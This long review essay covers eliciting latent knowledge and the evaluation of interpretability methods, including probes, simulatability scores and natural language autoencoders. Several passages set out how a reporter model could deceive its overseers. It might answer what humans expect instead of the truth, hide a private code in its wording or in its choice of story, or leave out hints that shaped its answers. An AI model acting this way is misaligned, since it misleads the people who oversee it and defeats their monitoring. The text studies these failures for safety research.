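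The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that an evaluation simulator is possible, but doesn't show how likely one is. Real training methods also have built-in priors that make some solutions more likely than others, and nobody has shown whether these priors favour honest answers.

Herman worried that researchers would reward explanations for matching people's mistaken expectations, and the human simulator matches those expectations on every question. Anyone who has only the footage will accept all its answers, because they are what that person would have concluded anyway. The answers therefore make people more confident without giving them new information. They also remove a safeguard, because the vault system searches for plans that people will rate highly, and if it chose a plan that fooled the camera, the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe.

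### Remedies that keep people's answers as the key

Christiano and colleagues assess remedies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. One coherent case is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the case is, so a rejected method might still usually work.

One remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the observer, such as a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only a few of the others will see no sign of tampering, so a reporter that simulates this observer will be penalized for answering wrongly. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all 100 flaws would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack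 that relied on physics nobody understands.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. The counterexample is a case where turning knowledge into something people understand takes much more computation than acquiring it through ordinary training. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training. Within that limit, people might still know less than the predictor.

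Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by searching directly for z, the beliefs that would let people predict the footage best. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the search works. Even then, z might not include concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted z could have accurate beliefs that predict the footage very well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room, which is what they care about.

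Another remedy penalises the reporter for computation. A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up the answer in what the predictor has already worked out. The counterexample is a predictor so large, with perhaps 10^13 variables, that looking things up takes longer than simulating a person, but it works only if a person's answers to the training questions can be simulated quickly. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of questions on which the direct translator would be reliably faster, so they consider this remedy more promising than the ones based on better labels.

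A variant penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late, but it can still favour a dishonest reporter. It is meant to penalise the human simulator, which needs the predicted footage, and the predictor computes that last. Suppose, though, that a robber first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera will be rigged, its results are enough to show that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that uses only those results and answers "yes" when asked if the diamond is safe needs less of the predictor's computation than an honest reporter, so it gets a smaller penalty.

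Researchers could also look for inconsistencies between scenes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include an example based on a proposal by Sam Marks. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then repeats this in half a second, a quarter of a second, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it happen. The direct translator gives similar answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". Training could therefore penalise a reporter for large changes in its answers between scenes that differ only slightly.

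It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The natural measure is the distance between the predictor's activations in the two scenes. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activations only slightly while greatly changing the world they describe, so even an honest reporter would change its answers abruptly. More generally, a dishonest reporter might learn to look consistent on any check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it always could, though they call their argument for this far from watertight.

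The fourth scene in the table suggests rewarding a reporter if its answers vary even when the footage is identical, since a human simulator's answers would stay the same. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a reporter uses the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary without depending on what happened to the diamond.

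ARC received 197 proposals for its prize and gave awards to 32. To win, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples that ARC had already published. ARC then described new counterexamples to several of the winning ideas, including the most popular one, which was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI.

### Whether honesty generalises in practice

Christiano and colleagues recognise that the worst case may not be typical. Optimists they have spoken to expect either that training on easy questions will be enough to produce honest answers to hard ones, or that people can rely on weaker AI systems until those systems help find a better method. ARC studies the worst case because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little time to replace it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

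Researchers can test the first hope with questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training. The reporter is usually a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the products to score a statement as true or false. Researchers often measure its success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking 0.

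Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one dataset, the model had to accept sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of just under 0.8, recovering 75% of the gap between 0.53, from a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers, and 0.87, from a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts.

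The truth and the model's output agreed on Alice's questions, so the labels did not determine which one a probe would follow. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but generalisation became less predictable in later layers.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe on a late layer can be badly misleading. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play the game, then fitted a probe to its final layer on ally prompts. On rival prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for the truth, so the true bit could still be decoded.

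A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced a real pair of reporters much like Christiano's. Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on the current prompt with one fitted on a different version of it. Both probes were right on every held-out ally case, but on the same rival cases, one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

This is a toy setting, and the prompt states the bit, so a probe may only be reading a copy of it. The inversion also doesn't always occur. In two models that gave rivals the same answer every time, probes fitted on ally prompts scored 0.815 and 0.969. The successful probe also had more examples overall and correct labels for rival cases, which nobody has for a question that people cannot check.

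*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the vault example by separating the truth from what a user believes. In its test cases, a model changed its answer to a science question after a user with an invented biography, such as a doctorate in mathematics, stated a preferred answer. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the cases where the model gave in to the user.

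A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including cases where the model gave in, did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the researchers needed labelled examples of the model giving in to find it. Probes trained on ordinary statements did worse on these cases in models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a chat assistant. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, they scored 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it.

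Training on easy questions can also fail simply because the model can't do the hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty. They trained models on one tenth of the questions at a time and tested them on the other tenths. The gains were limited and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than with no extra training. An earlier study by Hase and colleagues, however, had found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data.

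Kordi and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure difficulty. Their difficulty rankings mostly correlated only weakly with human measures such as school grade, so a question that people cannot check may be easy for a model. Their experiment also measured accuracy rather than honesty, and when a model gets a hard question wrong, accuracy alone cannot show whether it lacked the answer or gave the one people would expect.

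Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods designed for tasks beyond human ability. Some used no labels, and one trained a probe on easy comparisons of numbers. In one test, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

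The probe trained on number comparisons had one clear success, distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, though only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion weights. No method did well reliably, which Canavan and colleagues could see because they had the correct answers. Someone using such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice would not have those answers, and might learn that the method had failed only after the failure had done serious harm.

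## Predicting the model's answers instead of the correct ones

Researchers can score an interpretation by its simulatability, which is how well its readers predict the model's answers. A prediction counts as right only if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is a mistake. The test works even when nobody knows the correct answer, because anyone who can run the model can find out what it answers.

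### Two prediction tasks

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tasks of this kind. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, if the snow-detecting network labels a photograph of a husky on snow as a husky, a reader who believes that the network's key unit fires on snow would replace the snow with grass to change the label, while one who believes that it fires on huskies would replace the dog.

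*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reversed the second task by having the experimenter change the input and people predict the model's new output. This is easier to run at scale because participants don't have to invent an edit. Later papers, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), call this version "counterfactual simulation".

To do well at forward simulation, a reader needs a rule that holds across many inputs, whereas knowing what mattered in one input can be enough for counterfactual simulation.

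### Which cases test an interpretation

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who knows the subject perfectly but has never heard of the model can predict its answers with 95% accuracy by always giving the correct answer. They would score the same if they were given a false interpretation of the model and ignored it. We can therefore tell whether an interpretation helps only from the 50 questions the model gets wrong.

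A test of only the model's errors would be no better, since anyone who noticed could give the wrong answer every time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. With 50 of each, the expert who ignores the interpretation scores 50 out of 100, and a reader who knows exactly how the model works scores 100. In the counterfactual test, they made sure that half of the edits changed the model's output.

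In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants saw 20 reviews with a model's outputs and then predicted its output for 10 new ones. The experimenters repeatedly warned them to simulate the model instead of giving their own judgments of the reviews. Their accuracy was already quite high before they saw any explanations, which left little room for the explanations to help.

For the husky network, the choice of cases decides the result. Here the readers see only the photograph, not whether the unit fires. They know that the network outputs "husky" when the unit fires, and they can tell a husky from other dogs. The table shows how many of the network's outputs they would predict correctly, assuming that half the dogs in each group face left.

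| What the reader has | 1,000 training photographs | 200 new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A: "fires on snow" | 1,000 | 200 |
| B: "fires on huskies" | 1,000 | 0 |
| C: the list of weights, without a computer | 1,000 | 0 |
| D: "fires on dogs that face left" | 500 | 100 |
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" | 1,000 | 0 |

The reader of C cannot do the arithmetic, so in the table we assume that they name the breed instead. With a computer, they would predict all 1,200 outputs. Simulatability therefore depends on both whether an interpretation is true and what readers can do with it.

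The true sentence about dogs did best when the answer key was each dog's breed and the data included the new photographs, but it does not help readers predict the network's outputs on those photographs. However, the advantage of A over B also depends on hiding the activations. If readers could see whether the unit fired, they would predict every output correctly with either interpretation, because the activation determines the output regardless of what the unit is called.

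An answer key is also not enough when readers can't tell what is in the input. In the vault example, the reporter's answers might depend on where the diamond is or on what a viewer would believe. If a thief fools the camera perfectly, readers given either interpretation will predict the answer "yes, the diamond is safe", since they believe it themselves. The experimenters can run the reporter to see its answer, but the readers' predictions won't distinguish the two interpretations unless somebody first tells them about the theft.

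### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, people see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output for that same input. Hase and Bansal point out that this can make the task trivial, because the explanation may give away the answer, a problem called answer leakage. For example, LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input by a simple weighted sum, displays the model's predicted probability along with the important features. People can read the answer off the display without learning anything that helps them predict the output for the next input.

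Explanations in words can also leak the model's answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model answered "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this explanation can pick the model's answer without reading the question. But the explanation also contains a reason, and people explain things in the same way. The researchers estimate that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time in one of their datasets and 97% in the other, so they could not simply discard every explanation that did so.

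Their solution is to score the two kinds separately. For each case, let C(input, explanation) be 1 if an observer who sees both predicts the model's answer correctly, and 0 otherwise. Let C(input) be the same for an observer who sees only the input. The gain from the explanation is

gain = C(input, explanation) − C(input)

An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, gives the two groups equal weight, however many cases each contains:

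LAS = ½ × (average gain where the explanation does not leak + average gain where it leaks)

Suppose that 80 out of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 cases, the observer is right 60 times from the input alone and 80 times with the explanation, an average gain of 0.25. On the other 20, the observer is right 12 times from the input alone and 8 times with the explanation, an average gain of −0.20. Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 88%, but the adjusted score is only ½ × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

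Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5, as the observer. They scored explanations from four systems, also built on T5, and explanations written by people. These are the results on the common-sense questions:

| Who or what wrote the explanation | Observer's accuracy with it | LAS, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A system that writes a case for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
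| A system that writes an explanation, then answers from it | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| A model that answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The explanations with the highest accuracy have an adjusted score indistinguishable from zero. Ranking by accuracy alone would have placed them above the explanations written by people.

Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could get the answer from the explanation alone. A method trained to please such raters could therefore learn to restate the answer in its explanations.

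To check T5's judgements, three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 cases. They agreed with T5 fairly well about which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53) and less well about which ones helped (0.29). T5 often missed leaks that the researchers noticed.

The correction is also incomplete. Within the leaking group, "the answer is C" raises the observer's accuracy at least as much as a real reason would, and it gets the same credit. The formula limits how much a method can gain from leaks, but it does not distinguish a reason from a restatement of the answer. In a cleaner test, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs without seeing explanations, so a leaked answer can't help them.

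### What people learn from explained examples

To test forward simulation, Hase and Bansal had participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs on new inputs. Participants next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw the explanation of an input and predicted the model's output on an edited version of that input. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. The inputs were film reviews and census records, and each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation.

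Only two results were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the census records, and explanations that compare an input with a similar known case raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual test. But the researchers made 20 comparisons, and about one would have reached this level by chance. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed them "why the system thought what it did". The study found no sign that people who gave higher ratings predicted the model better, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a modest effect.

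In one of the failures, the model had judged a sentence containing "a bittersweet film" positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as a condition for this. According to the explanation, the output would very probably be positive if "bittersweet" was there, but this gave people no idea what would happen without it. When the review was edited to have "teary" instead, along with two other changes, the output became negative. After seeing the various explanations, people gave 7 correct answers out of 13.

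Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study with heat-maps of images. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the three main analyses cover the 723 who passed the study's checks. Each person saw only one kind of heat-map or none, which removes the practice effect of taking a test twice. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs and then predicted its output on seven new images without heat-maps.

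A control group saw heat-maps that a simple vision algorithm had made without using the network. If coloured pictures helped merely by holding people's attention, this group should have improved too. It did not, and on two of the three tasks it did slightly worse than people who saw no heat-maps.

The first task was a real version of the husky example, with photographs of huskies and wolves and a network that relied on the background. Half of the images were ones the network got wrong. By the third round, people who had seen no heat-maps correctly predicted 63% of the network's outputs, and those who had seen the most helpful kind, Grad-CAM, predicted 84%. The second task was to tell apart the leaves of two plant families, which few people can do by eye. Three methods helped with this task. Grad-CAM was not one of them, but Saliency, which had helped little with huskies, did as well as any.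 None of the six methods helped with the third task, which used kit foxes and red foxes.

Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness called Deletion, which removes the pixels that the heat-map ranks as most important and records how far the network's score for its answer falls. Heat-maps that cause a steeper fall count as more faithful. Usefulness and Deletion scores did not rise together, and on the husky and leaf tasks some of the least useful methods were among the best by Deletion.

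The study shows that a good Deletion score is not evidence that a heat-map will help people. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because it compares six methods on one measure, and Deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. A photograph with its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the network trained on, and the score depends on what replaces the pixels.

Colin and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure on foxes. A heat-map shows which regions of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those regions mattered. For the huskies, knowing that the network used the ground is enough, because snow and grass look nothing alike. For the foxes, a reader may learn that the ears matter and still not know which ear shape the network classifies as a kit fox. The researchers estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked,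 and the methods were less useful where the similarity was higher. A heat-map can therefore be faithful and simple but still omit what a reader needs to predict the network's next output.

### Models that explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses counterfactual simulation to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. It counts an explanation as faithful if it improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers. This definition is unusual because it makes faithfulness a kind of utility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for instance, lists faithfulness and utility as separate dimensions of quality.

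The questions come from seven public datasets and include whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and what a car should do when every option kills someone. A model answers one question and explains its answer. An observer predicts the model's answer to a second question, first without the explanation and then with it.

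For most datasets, the second question describes another record that differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Earlier tests had inserted random words or used a language model to generate the edits, which can produce medically impossible patients. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset.

Since observers already predict many answers without help, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

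(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That gain of 9.55 points is 35% of the 27.5 points needed to reach perfect accuracy. Across 18 models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3), this share ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It was lowest for the smallest Qwen model and rose with size within that family, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

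The observers were five language models. The paper calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and 6% to 9% for most of the larger models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so an accurate explanation would probably have mentioned the victims' sex.

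The averages combine very different results across subjects. The explanations delivered 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, the figure on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better without its explanations.

Two further results make the gain harder to interpret. In the first, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to the first model's computation, yet its explanations delivered 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own, or about nine tenths of the benefit. The explanations could still be accurate, because models trained on similar text may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, but most of the gain is not evidence that a model can report on itself. The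 remaining difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the family, is better evidence of that ability, and the researchers take it as a sign of privileged self-knowledge.

The other result is that, without explanations, the observers expected too many changes. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. The paper rightly counts this as the correction of an error, but any text that argues firmly for the original answer might make an observer more inclined to predict it again, whether or not the reasons are the model's own. The two observers that wrongly predicted changes least often also gained the least accuracy, about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

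Some of the shortfall arises because a model that gives different answers when asked the same question twice can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated that even an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would reach only 78% of the possible improvement for one Qwen model. That model's explanations produced 36%. For a Gemma model, the limit was 91% and the explanations produced 35%.

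### Hints that the model leaves out

Earlier studies had reached more pessimistic conclusions. Turpin and colleagues (2023), Chua and Evans (2025), and Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If removing a hint changed the model's answer, the hint must have influenced it. The researchers could then check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, and often it did not.

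Both findings can be true of the same model. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease from age and chest pain but adopt any diagnosis the user suggests, while its explanations mention only age and chest pain. Observers who read those explanations will predict its answers well when the second patient is older than the first, but badly when the second question drops the user's suggestion. Because the 7,000 pairs vary patients, employees and pedestrians but not hints, the model's average score would not reflect this omission, or the omission of any other cause that the pairs never vary.

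*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that hint tests stop working as models improve, since a model that ignores the hint has no influence to disclose. A low rate of omissions might then mean only that the hints no longer affect the model's answers. The paper concedes that its own measure is an average, unsuited to settings that need a worst-case guarantee. It also leaves open whether explanations stay as informative when a model has a reason to hide something.

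Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, argue that planted hints are too narrow, and look instead for the causes of behaviour that nobody planted. They run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A second AI system picks out surprising responses and edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a piece of code. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the second system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors.

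Such edits provide questions with known answers. An observer sees the original exchange and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. The edit counts as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less.

Karvonen and colleagues used these questions to test three tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools helped the observer predict better than it could from the exchange alone. The result held for two target models and for observers from three companies. The descriptions did change the observer's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. They usually mentioned both the feature in the edit and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool described the feature as causing the behaviour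 for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

This is a hard test because the observer was a strong language model that could already infer a good deal from the exchange. The descriptions might still be true. Someone can know that a model represents the idea of a range near the point where it makes an error without knowing that renaming two variables would remove the error.

### Right predictions from a wrong account

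People can predict a model's outputs perfectly from a false account of how it produces them. Suppose units 12 and 40 of the husky network both fire on snow, but only unit 40 affects the output. According to one interpretation, the network answers "husky" because unit 12 detects snow. Readers of this interpretation will predict the output correctly on every possible photograph, and so will readers of the true one, which names unit 40. But an engineer who switched off unit 12 to stop the network from relying on snow would find that nothing had changed.

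In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the false interpretation has behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is enough for many purposes. A person deciding whether to trust the network with a photograph of a husky on grass doesn't need to know which unit detects the snow. Karvonen and colleagues are careful to define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation. A good prediction score should not be taken as support for a claim about a particular unit, which has to be tested by intervening on that unit.

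Readers' own knowledge can distort the score in either direction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example from Chen and colleagues in which a true explanation fails to help. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader who fully understands the model's method may still predict the wrong answer, because they don't know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

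More often, an observer's own knowledge makes an explanation look better than it is. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. With only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. A language model that matched all the classifier's correct outputs would also have to match 40% of its errors to reach 70%. The language models had seen no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have made some of the same errors independently.

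Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore removes an observer's advantage from knowing the correct answers, but not the advantage from making mistakes similar to the model's. Measuring the gain over an observer with no explanation, as Hase and Bansal did, addresses this problem, and in these experiments the gains were small. For the label "dentist", one method gave the words "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor", and another gave "dentistry" and "teeth". Across the three professions in that test (dentist, physician and surgeon), observers scored 71.2% with either method.

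Poché and colleagues also tried hiding the names of the labels, so that observers had to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1" and could no longer solve the task by knowing what a surgeon is. Hiding the names brought back answer leakage in a new form. The researchers added a dummy method that explained each output only by giving the name of its label, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". These explanations contain no information about how the classifier works, but they let observers learn which class was which and go back to solving the task themselves, and the dummy method beat every real one. Poché and colleagues recommend including a similar method in any comparison that hides the labels, and using more of the model's errors as test cases.

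## Explanations scored by another model

Many of the simulatability studies used a language model as the observer instead of a person. Other researchers trained systems to produce explanations that help a second model succeed at a task. The second model has to use the explanation, and nobody rates how convincing it sounds, so the system gains nothing by making it persuasive.

### Usefulness to another AI

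The most popular winning idea in ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge used this approach. In the vault example, its proponents hoped that an honest reporter's answers would be more useful than a human simulator's because they contain information that the camera footage lacks.

In the most common version the Alignment Research Center received, a second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when those guesses are accurate. In other versions, the second AI predicts later footage or defends the sensors against tampering.

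The counterexample is a reporter that sends the second AI a private code. It can hide a message in its choice of wording for an answer, where no person would notice it, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time, independently of the others. Honest answers then carry about 0.47 bits of information each, or 9.4 bits in all. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses the 20 answers as a code can send 20 bits, which would make its answers more useful to the second AI than honest ones.

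Several entrants tried to block such codes by removing differences in phrasing or by requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied with a reporter that picks a complete, consistent story and encodes its message in the choice of story. When tampering is possible, many such stories fit the same footage.

ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, because encoding a message in a consistent story may take too much computation. The proposal is most plausible when the second AI has too little computation to decode anything complicated.

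### Predicting a neuron's activity from a label

To label a neuron, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most and note what these have in common. In their history of the field, Šekrst and Geld describe how Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model in 2023 to automate this for GPT-2, an early language model. The team scored each label by how well a model given the label could predict the neuron's activations on further text. Other researchers later applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a mixture of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

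This method scores an explanation against the neuron's own activation, which is a big improvement on using the correct labels in the training data. But as the OpenAI researchers themselves pointed out, the score cannot distinguish an explanation that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

Suppose we score labels for the snow unit in the husky network by the correlation between predicted and real activations, counting 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it does not. On the 1,000 training photographs, "fires on snow" and "fires on huskies" both score a perfect 1. On the 200 new photographs, which separate huskies from snow, the false label, "fires on huskies", scores −1. On all 1,200 photographs together, it scores 0.67, while the true label still scores 1. A researcher who hadn't thought to separate huskies from snow would therefore give the false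 label a perfect score, and adding only a few photographs that separate them would still leave its score fairly high.

### How natural language autoencoders work

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, used English text as the code. They built the autoencoder from two adapted copies of the model they wanted to interpret, called the target.

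1. The target reads some text. The researchers record its activation h, a long list of numbers, at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. The activation h takes the place of one of the words in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a few short passages, z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
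4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The autoencoders in the paper, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached 0.6 to 0.8. The squared error was therefore between 20% and 40% of what it would be from guessing the average every time.

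This reward doesn't require z to be readable, or even related to the meaning of h. The verbaliser had also never been given an activation in place of a word, and at first it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both copies a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 never saw an activation, so its summaries were guesses based on the text.

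During the reinforcement learning that followed, a KL divergence penalty kept the verbaliser's wording close to what it had been after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. This roughly matches ARC's counterexample, in which two models cooperate through text that no person can follow.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a less obvious code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The variance explained fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

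The reconstructor doesn't reward persuasive writing, but the warm start introduces it. The fluent, analytical style comes from the summaries by Opus 4.5, and the penalty preserves that style whether or not the content is accurate. Šekrst and Geld worry about how this looks to outsiders. They consider the technical paper careful, but not the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who had read only the announcement might take a description as testimony, or the absence of anything suspicious as proof that nothing is wrong.

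### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text given to the target. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims substantial and found that it stayed roughly flat through training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of that autoencoder's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other named things and 24% of its claims about specific details.

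Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help identify the false claims by deleting one claim at a time from a description and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

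### Picking out a state without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that a better reconstructor would not solve the problem, because a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without correctly describing what that activation does in the network. A good reconstruction therefore shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation.

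Their example describes an activation as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state. A safety researcher would care about the second part, which makes a claim about the state's role.

The table compares the true second half with three alternatives, using invented reconstruction errors. The social-class version comes from Šekrst and Geld, and the apology is an added example.

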